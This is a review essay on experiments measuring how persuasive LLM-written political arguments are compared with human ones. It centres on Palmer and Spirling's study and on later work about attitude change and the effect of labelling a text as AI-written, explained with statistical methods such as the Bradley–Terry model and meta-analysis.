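# Political arguments written by language models: how convincing people find them, and what changes when the AI author is named

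## The Palmer and Spirling experiment

Palmer and Spirling (2024), in *Political Science*, compared political arguments written by people with those written by a large language model. They reported that judges who did not know who had written each argument found the model's arguments at least as convincing as the human ones, while judges who knew preferred the human ones.

Palmer and Spirling's *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing and Novel Ways About Politics* examines whether a large language model (LLM) can compete with people at arguing for and against positions in US politics. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in reply to a prompt, the question or instruction a user gives it. The article starts from the idea that all politics relies on rhetorical appeals and that making arguments is perhaps a uniquely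 human ability. Palmer was a doctoral candidate at New York University at the time, and Spirling is a professor of politics at Princeton.

### What a judge's choice measures

Judges made paired comparisons, in which they saw two arguments and picked the stronger one. This method avoids having to interpret scores on a rating scale, but it measures only relative strength, so the winner of a pair may still be a poor argument.

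In a blind comparison, readers are not told who or what wrote the text. An authorship label is a statement beside the text identifying the author as a person or an AI. The disclosure penalty is any drop in readers' evaluation of an AI-written text once they see the label.

Researchers distinguish perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing readers say an argument is, from attitude change, which is how far readers' own positions move after reading it. The two can differ because a reader can pick the stronger of two arguments for more immigration and still want less immigration. Measuring attitude change requires a baseline or a control group. For example, in the experiments described in Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, participants stated their support for a policy before and after reading a message.

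Palmer and Spirling's judges assessed how persuasive the arguments seemed. Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, class such judgments as a proxy for persuasion, since a message can score well without changing the reader's own stance. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, add that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overstate real persuasion, because respondents give answers that make them look good or respond to a hypothetical situation.

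If the overstatement is the same for human and LLM texts, it matters less, because it cancels out when a judge compares the two. It matters more if one side's texts have a quality that makes readers rate them as more convincing but does little to change readers' minds. Fluency is an obvious candidate, and the LLM's texts did differ from the human ones in how easy they were to read.

### How the experiment ran

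The arguments dealt with contested questions in American politics. As an example, Palmer and Spirling cite the polling company Gallup, which has asked Americans over the years whether immigration should stay at its present level, increase or decrease. Each answer is a position that a person or a language model can argue for.

The human arguments came from crowdsourced workers, people who do small jobs online for pay. The machine arguments came from an open-source LLM, which anyone can download and run, unlike the OpenAI GPT models used in many other early experiments. One scientific advantage of an open model is that other researchers can rerun a downloaded copy unchanged years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model that it offers only as a service. The article's notes refer to Spirling's earlier defence of open models. Palmer, Spirling and Noah Smith also argued, in the title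 of a 2024 piece, that using proprietary models in academic research "requires explicit justification".

An LLM can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, and some of the answers are useless. Palmer and Spirling therefore generated 300 arguments for four prompts to estimate how many would be usable. They also curated both the workers' and the LLM's arguments, selecting which ones entered the experiment.

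The judges worked on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared human and machine arguments and judged their relative strength. The experiment randomly assigned each judge to one of two groups. The control group judged without knowing who had written the arguments, while the treatment group was told the author of each one. According to Rogiers and colleagues, the machine was labelled "AI algorithm".

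In the treatment group, every text was truthfully labelled as human- or machine-written, so judges who preferred a human text may have done so because of the label or because the text was better. Only a comparison with the control group can separate these explanations. If both groups judged the same arguments and random assignment made the groups comparable, any difference between their choices comes from the labels.

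### What the judges chose

When authorship was hidden, the LLM's arguments were "at least on a par with human efforts" at convincing judges, according to the abstract. Rogiers and colleagues describe these unlabelled choices as about even. They call the effect of the labels slight, because some judges' preference moved to the human text but there was no general move away from the LLM's. Palmer and Spirling themselves report "a preference for human over LLM arguments" among judges who were told who wrote each text.

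The two results are consistent. The blind comparison reflects judges' views of the texts alone, while the labelled one also reflects their beliefs about the source. Similarly, a consumer who cannot tell two wines apart may still prefer the one from the better-known vineyard. One might still wonder whether the blind or the labelled preference deserves more respect.

Palmer and Spirling also report that the LLM's arguments were novel. This affects how to interpret the blind result, because a model trained on a great deal of human political writing might do well by repeating familiar arguments. The judges would then have shown only that they like arguments people had already made. Novelty is evidence against that explanation, but its strength depends on what the arguments were compared with. An argument that no crowd worker wrote in response to the same prompt may still appear in the model's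 training text, and it would be very hard to establish for any model that it doesn't.

Rogiers and colleagues report that the LLM's arguments were also easier to read and more positive in tone than the human ones. The judges may therefore have been rewarding clear and cheerful prose, at least in part. A blind choice between whole texts cannot separate the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the writing. This may not matter much to a campaign that wants convincing leaflets, but it does matter if the question is whether machines can reason about politics as well as people do.

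Language models don't always argue in a plain style. In a comparison by Carrasco-Farré, described in the same survey, arguments from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had more complex grammar than human arguments and used more moral language. Readability seems to vary with the model, the prompt and the human writers it is compared with.

### The Bradley–Terry model of paired choices

Paired choices do not rank anything by themselves. Argument A may have beaten B, and C may have beaten D, without A and C ever meeting. The Bradley–Terry model is a common way round this. It gives each argument i a single number a_i for its strength, and sets the probability that a judge picks i over j at

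P(i beats j) = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_i) + exp(a_j)).

The odds that i wins are the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses, which equals exp(a_i − a_j). The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is then a_i − a_j. The model's predictions depend only on differences between strengths, so adding ten to every argument's strength would not change them.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the Bradley-Terry model to work on chess that Zermelo published in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians have since fitted it to college sports, wine tastings and citations between journals. One way to derive the model is to require that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at six to one, or about 86 per cent of the time,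 even if no judge compared A with C.

Spirling had already used the model to study political arguments. In *Testing the power of arguments in referendums*, Loewen, Rubenson and Spirling (2012) reported a survey experiment they ran during the October 2007 referendum on electoral reform in Ontario, Canada. They showed each respondent one of six arguments for the first-past-the-post voting system and one of six for a mixed-member proportional system, then asked which system the respondent supported. The answer is closer to a political position than a judgment about which text is stronger would be. Among other results, they found a bias towards the existing system, known as status quo bias.

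The model can treat the effect of an authorship label in much the same way as such a bias, as a fixed amount added to or subtracted from one side's log-odds of winning, whatever the arguments' strength. In a hypothetical example, an argument by a person and one by an LLM are equally strong, so judges who see no labels split 50–50. If labels lower the LLM text's log-odds by 0.2, its probability of winning becomes exp(−0.2) / (exp(−0.2) + 1), or about 45 per cent.

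The same penalty would change far fewer choices if one argument were much stronger than the other. If the AI text won 95 per cent of blind choices, a penalty of 0.2 would lower that only to about 94. A label can shift choices most when judges are otherwise undecided, as the even split in the blind comparison suggests they were.

Small shifts are also hard to measure. An experimenter would need roughly 1,600 independent choices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Several choices by the same judge are not fully independent, so they provide less information than the same number of choices by different people. An even split needs similar care, because a small experiment may have too little data to detect a difference between human and machine.

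Another problem with applying the simple model to politics is that it assigns each argument a single strength, whoever the judge is. If half the judges love an argument and the other half hate it, it gets a middling score, although hardly any of them find it middling. Hamilton and colleagues mention extended versions that account for differences between judges, and these seem more suitable for questions like immigration.

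### How far the results reach

Palmer and Spirling aptly call their findings "possibility" results. The blind comparison shows that an LLM can produce arguments about as convincing as human ones, but not that LLMs usually do so or would on every issue. Better models would not overturn this finding, because it requires only that some model has matched a group of human writers. The preference for human authors, however, could weaken or strengthen, since it depends on what the public thinks of AI.

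Curation also limits the blind result. Parity holds for output that people had selected, which tells us little about what the model would produce with nobody checking. If, hypothetically, only one generated argument in five were fit to use, the experiment would describe only that fifth. How much this matters depends on the use. A campaign office with staff to discard bad drafts works under conditions similar to the experiment's, but a network of automated accounts that posts whatever the model returns does not. It is also unclear how much selection helps. Rogiers and colleagues cite one later experiment in which messages that people had picked from several AI drafts did no better, statistically, than unselected ones.

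The human arguments came from crowd workers, who are ordinary people doing a small paid job, so an LLM's matching them does not show that it can match a speechwriter or an experienced politician. Curation presumably removed the weakest human entries too, which makes the benchmark somewhat tougher than raw crowd work, but the remaining entries are still limited by the skill and effort of their writers. The people who judge texts on MTurk are also not a representative sample of American voters.

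The most awkward problem for the labelled comparison is uneven dropout, which Palmer and Spirling report in a note to the article. The control group was slightly larger through random chance, which is harmless, but several more people in the treatment group than in the control group failed to complete the task adequately and so dropped out of the analysis. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start. If the labels then influence who finishes, the judges who remain in each group may no longer be comparable.

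An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose each group has 200 judges, who each make one choice. In both groups 100 favour the AI text and 100 the human text, and the labels change nobody's mind. Now suppose that ten judges in the labelled group, all of whom favour the AI text, rush through the task and are not counted. The AI text's share falls to 90 out of 190, or 47 per cent, which looks like a disclosure penalty though none exists. If the ten had instead quit in annoyance at being asked to read a machine's opinions, and would all have chosen the human text, the AI text's share would have risen to 53 per cent, enough to hide a real penalty of about three percentage points.

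So the bias could go in either direction, and "several" suggests that it was small. But the label effect was also small, so even a small bias could matter. A standard check is to count every excluded judge first as a vote for the AI text, then as a vote for the human text, and see whether the preference for human authors holds in both cases. The blind result is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on comparing the control group with the judges who saw labels.

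If the preference for human authors is real, Palmer and Spirling suggest that voters may see LLMs as potentially dangerous. They also advise politicians to keep in mind the related "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes exist. They are right to be tentative about the danger, because a judge might pick the human argument out of fear of the machine or out of goodwill towards a person who took the trouble to write, and the recorded choice would be the same.

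## Comparisons with authorship hidden

Palmer and Spirling measured how persuasive people found the arguments. Other researchers have measured attitude change directly, mostly without telling readers who wrote the text. They also found no clear difference between human writers and early models, but more recent models have mostly changed attitudes more than human writers have.

### Lay writers against GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

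The closest counterpart is the Stanford Sociology paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Hui Bai and four co-authors ran three experiments on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. They preregistered all three, filing their research questions and planned analysis before collecting data so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

The first experiment, with 1,203 people, concerned a ban on smoking in public places and used OpenAI's GPT-3. The second, with 2,016 people, concerned a ban on assault weapons and used GPT-3.5. For each topic, the model wrote fifty messages of roughly 200 to 300 words, and online workers wrote another fifty from the same instructions. All the workers already favoured the policy, and the most persuasive of them could win $100. Each reader saw one message at random, while a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of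 skiing. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100.

The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support, compared with the control group.

| Source of the message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, drafts taken at random | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| LLM, drafts picked by people | 5.04 | 2.35 |
| Lay writers | 3.36 | 2.35 |

These shifts are small, which is normal for political messages. The third experiment, with 1,610 people and four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, found an effect of 3.15 points for GPT-3.5. It included no human-written arguments, so it can show whether LLMs persuade people but not whether they are as persuasive as human writers.

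Palmer and Spirling had curated their texts, so the use of random drafts matters most for interpreting their result. In this study, the LLM roughly matched lay writers even though nobody had removed its bad drafts.

For the middle row of the table, 300 people per topic each read five of the LLM's drafts and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. With both topics pooled, the chosen drafts beat random ones by an estimated 0.94 points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.01 to 1.88. A gain of 0.94 would be about a third of what the random drafts achieved, so this result is not good evidence that curation is useless.

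Readers also rated the LLM's messages as the work of someone better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, but worse at storytelling. In the second experiment, about 94 per cent of people who read an LLM message assumed that a human had written it. The LLM's messages did not change attitudes more than the human ones, despite the higher ratings for logic and information.

### Why a missing difference does not prove equality

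On the smoking ban, the LLM's messages were more persuasive than the lay writers' by 0.26 points, with an interval from −1.60 to 2.12. The results are therefore consistent with the LLM being anywhere from about half as persuasive as the lay writers to about 60 per cent more persuasive. On assault weapons, the lay writers' messages were more persuasive by 0.52 points, with an interval from 1.74 points in their favour to 0.70 in the LLM's.

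Showing that two things are equal takes a different test. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole interval falls within that margin. Neither experiment would pass with a margin of one point. Both would pass with a margin of three points, but by that standard a message that persuades nobody would also count as equal to one that works about as well as the lay writers' messages did on assault weapons.

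The Stanford Sociology team did report some positive evidence for equality, with Bayes factors of about 25 and 23. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so 25 means that the results were 25 times more likely if there was no difference than under the rival hypothesis that there was one. The figure depends heavily on how large a difference the rival hypothesis assumes. In the smoking experiment, the same method gave a Bayes factor of more than seven in favour of no difference between picked and random drafts, even though the estimated gap of 1.45 points was 40 per cent of the random drafts' effect. The most these data support is roughly that there was no large difference.

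### Political consultants against GPT-4

Online workers are a weak standard of comparison, even with $100 at stake. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead recruited eight professional political consultants. The consultants and GPT-4 wrote arguments of under 200 words for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants were about half Democrats and half Republicans. Apart from a control group, each read one message per issue and then reported their views.

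GPT-4's messages outperformed the consultants' by 3.01 points on a 100-point scale when they supported the statements, and by 2.35 points when they opposed them. These figures are for messages written from a plain prompt, and the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. Telling GPT-4 to write as a partisan Democrat or Republican made no significant difference overall.

GPT-4's lead was larger on right-leaning positions than on left-leaning ones. It led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 that deportation is good, and 6.3 that vaccine mandates are bad. On the left-leaning positions, it led by 1.5 points on vaccines and 0.9 on elections and trailed by 0.1 on deportation, but none of these three gaps is statistically distinguishable from zero.

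All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been bad at arguing for things they thought false, although their right-leaning messages were no shorter than their left-leaning ones. Republican consultants might have closed the gap. Even so, GPT-4 roughly matched professionals writing for their own side, which is a much stronger result than matching crowd workers.

Even so, the professionals were not at their best. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that consultants often work in teams, may spend weeks on a message, and may be more used to slogans and speeches than to texts of this length. The study also used only three human messages for each position, so one weak message could substantially lower the human average.

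In this experiment, more than 22 per cent of readers' guesses about authorship named an AI, compared with about 5 per cent in the Stanford team's experiment a year earlier. Among people who had read only human-written messages, the figure was 25 per cent. Readers still wonder who wrote a message when the author is hidden, but they suspected human and AI messages about equally, so their suspicion should not bias the comparison much.

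### What the pooled evidence says

In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of existing studies. It covered seven studies with 17,422 participants and twelve separate comparisons of LLMs with people. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average for the LLM − average for people) / standard deviation.

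The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread, and the full formula adds a small correction for small samples.

The pooled g was 0.02. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, LLMs would lead by half a point, and the 95 per cent interval (−0.048 to 0.093) would run from 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 points in favour of LLMs. That range is wide compared with the effect of an entire message, which moved the Stanford team's readers by only two to four points. Like the single experiments, the pooled analysis found no difference but did not rule out one large enough to matter to a campaign.

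The twelve comparisons would give somewhat different results even if they all measured the same thing, because each has a limited sample. I² estimates how much of the variation goes beyond that kind of chance. Here it is about 76 per cent, so there is probably no single gap between LLMs and people to estimate. LLMs did better in some settings and worse in others, and 0.02 is the average of these results. The interval around it describes the average across settings and is a poor forecast for any particular one.

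This is unsurprising given the mix of studies. Six comparisons dealt with politics, four with health, one with propaganda and one with a quiz. Five involved conversations and seven used single messages. Only two comparisons in the politics category used single messages, and both came from the Stanford Sociology experiments. The meta-analysis therefore adds little independent evidence about the kind of test Palmer and Spirling ran.

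Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and topic. No factor had a significant effect by itself, but together they accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between studies. However, the researchers fitted six coefficients to twelve data points, and the result implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 ones. They warn, surely rightly, that the analysis may be overfitted, meaning that it describes chance features of these particular studies.

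A later analysis shows how much the result depends on which studies are included. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) gave a similar question to an automated system that finds studies and pools their results. It produced a g of 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226), a small but statistically significant advantage for LLMs. Heterogeneity between studies was high (I² = 88 per cent). The system missed two of the original seven studies and added three others, one of them mistakenly, because it measured which messages people preferred. The question also allowed a looser set of comparison messages.

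Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they lie within 0.20 of each other. But that tolerance is ten times the original estimate, and only one of the two intervals includes zero. It seems better to conclude that neither average is very stable.

### Newer models and longer exchanges

Most of the single-message studies used models that are now several generations old. Some of the most relevant recent evidence on short texts comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion and then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their views. Most made no changes. Readers who did not know which version they were reading rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative and nearly 10 points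 clearer than the unaided ones, on 100-point scales. Other readers found AI writing more persuasive the more it distorted how the writer came across. These are advantages in the prose, and a person had approved or edited each of the AI-assisted texts.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared newer models with campaign advertising. In August 2025 they randomly assigned people to chat with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4, to watch a human advocate in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, or to watch something unrelated. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised the share in favour by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5.

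The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in format might explain it. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could respond to objections, unlike a video. The video also showed its human advocate, so its authorship was not hidden. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can be more persuasive than an advertisement, but much weaker evidence that an LLM argues better than a person. The minimum wage comparison is even less reliable because the human video failed to display, and Chen and colleagues had to use a figure from an earlier experiment. Their second study, in November 2025, included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no human persuaders.

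Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed people's political attitudes more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Their 2025 paper in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported three experiments with 76,977 British participants and 19 LLMs. GPT-4o's message moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and people who talked to it instead moved 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

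Conversation may not always make LLMs more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. Still, the much larger British experiments suggest that single texts like Palmer and Spirling's understate how persuasive an LLM can be. Those experiments do not settle whether LLMs or people are more persuasive when both can converse.

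*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with human persuaders in chats about British policy. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an LLM. The LLMs moved attitudes 8.2 points further than random online workers did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and had three weeks' notice. Five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

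The LLMs' advantage seems to come largely from the amount they write. They answered in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then held the LLMs to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Against debaters who had since received extra coaching, the LLMs' lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Again the researchers detected no difference, but the coached debaters moved attitudes by almost ten points, so the uncertainty is far smaller relative to the effect than in the Stanford experiments.

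That result helps explain how LLMs can match people in short texts and beat them in open conversation. When one short argument is compared with another, as in Palmer and Spirling's study, an LLM has little chance to gain an advantage by saying more. When newer models were limited to human length and speed, only coached elite debaters matched them.

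## Experiments that change only the label

Palmer and Spirling labelled their texts truthfully, so the arguments marked as human differed from those marked as AI in wording as well as in label. A cleaner design gives everyone the same text and randomly varies only the stated author. This usually requires some deception, since the same text cannot truthfully carry both labels, and the experimenter then has to check that readers believed the label.

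### Ratings of the text and its author

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, used this design with 199 people in the UK. GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 100 words on health, finance and politics. They concerned made-up topics, such as a stomach drug called Celunova, so that nobody would already have a view. The average rating for the political arguments, out of 100, was 73.2 when the stated source was a political analyst, 66.5 for an average UK citizen, 61.7 for an AI trained on political data, and 54.6 for simply AI. The analyst's lead over both AI labels was statistically significant. The citizen's 12-point lead over the plain AI label narrowly missed significance, which is not surprising with only about 50 people per label.

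These penalties look large, but they are based on predictions about a fictional character. Participants read a dialogue in which one character showed the text to another, and then estimated how likely the second character was to act on it. They did not say whether the arguments had convinced them, and someone with no objection to AI might still expect other people to have one. Rogiers and colleagues cite the study as evidence that an AI label can reduce persuasive impact, which is a stronger claim than this measure supports.

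Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, had participants rate the author and the text separately. In the first of their four experiments, 1,003 Americans read advice from ChatGPT or a human expert on problems such as global warming and the reception of refugees. Only some were told who had written it. Revealing that the author was an AI lowered the author's rated competence from 5.35 to 4.95 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the advice and willingness to share it did not fall detectably, and the data were precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect on either.

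Böhm and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 1,301 people in total, using ChatGPT's advice on personal goals such as saving money. Rated competence fell again, by 0.43 and 0.30 points. The researchers again detected no drop in people's willingness to follow the advice, but they could not rule out a small one.

The lower opinion of the author did show when people had to choose an adviser. In the last experiment, 1,004 participants read one answer by a human expert and one by ChatGPT without knowing which was which, and on average rated ChatGPT's higher. They then picked an adviser for a different problem. Only 23 per cent chose the AI when they hadn't been told who wrote the earlier answers, compared with 32 per cent when they had. So people can prefer an AI's text and still prefer a human author, which is close to what Palmer and Spirling found.

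### Dislike of AI or favour for people

A choice between a text labelled human and one labelled AI cannot show which label did the work. The Bradley–Terry model makes this easy to see. Let a_AI and a_H be the strengths of the two arguments, and let d_AI and d_H be whatever each label adds to or subtracts from them. The log-odds that the AI text wins are then

(a_AI + d_AI) − (a_H + d_H).

Subtracting the blind comparison's log-odds from the labelled comparison's removes the arguments' own strengths and leaves d_AI − d_H, the effect of the AI label minus the effect of the human label. If that difference is −0.2, the AI label may have hurt its text by 0.2, or the human label may have helped the other text by 0.2. Both labels may also have helped, with the human label helping more. The preference for human authors in Palmer and Spirling's labelled group is compatible with all of these. An experimenter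 could try to separate the two effects by labelling only one text in each pair, but readers would probably guess who wrote the other.

The two effects are easier to separate if each reader judges texts from one source and some readers see no label. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, used this design with short product advertisements and messages for uncontroversial campaigns, such as recycling. Professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote some of the texts and GPT-4 wrote others. Zhang and Gosline randomly assigned the 1,203 participants to three groups. In the group that was told nothing about who wrote the texts, satisfaction averaged 5.29 on a seven-point scale for the AI's texts and 4.93 for the human ones.

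Revealing that a human expert had written a text raised readers' satisfaction with it by 0.09 points and the price they said they would pay for it by roughly 20 per cent. Readers also said they found the campaign messages slightly more convincing. Revealing that AI had written a text lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. A third group knew that top professionals and GPT-4 had written the texts, but not who had written which. They rated the human texts no higher than people who knew nothing about who wrote them did. This suggests that readers were rewarding human authorship itself, not just responding to the belief that the writer was competent.

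The paper's title slightly overstates the result, though. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of the AI label, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.16 to 0.06, so the penalty for AI could be as large as the bonus for humans. Böhm and colleagues, who also included an unlabelled group, drew the opposite conclusion because the AI label lowered the author's rated competence while the human label had no clear effect. But they asked readers about the author, whereas the first paper asked about the text. Perhaps readers rate an AI lower as an expert without rating its writing lower.

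### Labels and attitude change

The most direct test of whether labels make political messages less persuasive is *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, showed them a message about it, and asked again. GPT-4o wrote one message for each of four issues: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes, and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers corrected factual errors by hand but otherwise left the messages unchanged.

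Each participant read a message with a randomly chosen introduction, which described it as information "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", as information written by a policy expert with the same training, or just as information. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0 per cent believed it. Of those who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

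The messages moved attitudes by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much further people moved with the AI label than with each alternative, so a negative number means the AI label was less persuasive. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | All participants | Without those who doubted their label |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) | −1.82 (−3.74 to 0.10) |
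| AI label against no label | 0.11 (−1.73 to 1.96) | −0.09 (−1.96 to 1.78) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. But the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference between the AI and human labels, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Across all participants, the results are compatible with an AI label that reduces a message's effect by up to 30 per cent compared with a human label, or by up to 18 per cent compared with no label.

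The figures in the right-hand column may overstate how persuasive the messages were under the human label, because Gallegos and colleagues excluded 57 people who doubted that label and only 29 who doubted the AI label. Those 57 had correctly suspected an AI, and if they were also harder to persuade, excluding them inflated the result for the human label. Palmer and Spirling's experiment has the same weakness because of its uneven dropout.

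Older participants were an exception. They moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human label (interval 0.46 to 5.80), and the difference remained significant after a correction for testing several characteristics. The abstract nevertheless lists age among the characteristics across which the results were robust.

A more recent experiment did find that an AI label reduced attitude change. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debated it with a chatbot labeled as either an AI or a human. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human one, an estimated gap of 5.88 points with an interval from 2.58 to 9.17. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, reasoning that people feel less need to save face in front of a machine.

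That gap is probably too large. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. They checked that the two sets of people had similar beliefs beforehand, but the doubters may well have been less open to persuasion during the debate. Including the 87 would cut the gap to about 4 points if they had moved only as far as the AI-label group, and to less than 2 if they had not moved at all.

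Labels on images have had clearer effects. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in the claims that AI-generated images implied. An image is partly evidence that something happened, and knowing that an AI made it removes much of that evidence, whereas the quality of an argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

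### What readers take "AI" to mean

Naming an AI as the author can also improve how readers judge the source. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 2,116 people, who read a message that contradicted their view on universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Within each topic the message was the same, but the stated source was either an AI or a human. On healthcare, readers thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than another study participant. The same was true when the human was an expert on the topic.

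People reported being more receptive to opposing views on vaccination and gun control when the views came from an AI than when they came from a social media influencer or an advocacy group. Almost any source might look impartial next to an advocacy group, so these results are better evidence that people distrust campaigners than that they welcome AI. Lu and colleagues call the evidence on actual attitude change "preliminary".

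If AI benefits from seeming impartial, it should lose influence when people think it has taken sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this between December 2025 and January 2026. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. All knew they were talking to ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds over three rounds. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

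Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (interval 16 to 40). The milder partisan warning reduced it by 23 per cent. A general statement that AI systems may be biased, which did not specify a direction, had no detectable effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more in their conversations.

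Perceived neutrality may also explain why Ballot's team found a penalty for the AI label where Lu's found an advantage. In the COVID-19 debates, people rated the partner labeled as AI less neutral than the one labeled as human, while Lu's participants thought the reverse. But only the bias-warning experiment manipulated this perception. In the COVID-19 study, participants rated their partner after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds may be inclined to rate the person or AI that persuaded them as neutral.

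### Why the results differ

Palmer and Spirling's results may conflict less with those of Gallegos's team than they appear to. Palmer and Spirling found a slight shift towards human texts. Gallegos's team estimated a difference in the same direction between the AI and human labels, and their results don't rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. But the experiments differed in several ways, any of which could matter.

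One difference between these experiments is what they measured. Within a single experiment, Böhm's team found that a label could lower ratings of the author without changing ratings of the text, so the choice of question clearly matters. It is less clear that a label can affect ratings of a message without affecting attitude change, or the reverse. In Gallegos's experiment, the label changed neither judged accuracy nor attitudes. In the bias-warning experiment, the strongest warning lowered ChatGPT's perceived persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and its effect on beliefs by 0.22. None of these experiments recorded both a choice between two arguments and a change of attitude, which is the comparison needed here.

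Palmer and Spirling's judges also saw two arguments side by side, while Gallegos's participants saw one. This is the most likely source of the difference in results, because a judge who finds two arguments equally good can use the label to choose between them. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see one argument or two. The closest evidence is in *Me vs. the machine?*, where ratings of personal advice depended on the order in which people saw human and AI advice, and on whether they knew which was which.

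Researchers have tested the wording of the label more directly. Palmer and Spirling's judges saw the label "AI algorithm", which sounds less impressive than an expert model trained in US policy. Teigen's team compared a plain AI label with an expert one. The expert label scored 7 points higher on politics, but the difference was not significant in so small a sample. The bias warnings show that a description of an AI can matter a good deal, although they were whole paragraphs and contained much more information than a label.

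The studies also used different issues. Gallegos's team deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views, whereas Palmer and Spirling used contested ones such as immigration. People with firm views might look harder for a reason to dismiss an argument, and an AI label would give them one. Yet Lu's participants were more open to an AI on contested issues. Böhm's team assigned topics at random, and the fall in rated competence was similar across all five, but they did not measure attitude change on those topics. None of these experiments compared a label's effect on attitudes to polarised policies with its effect on attitudes to unpolarised ones.

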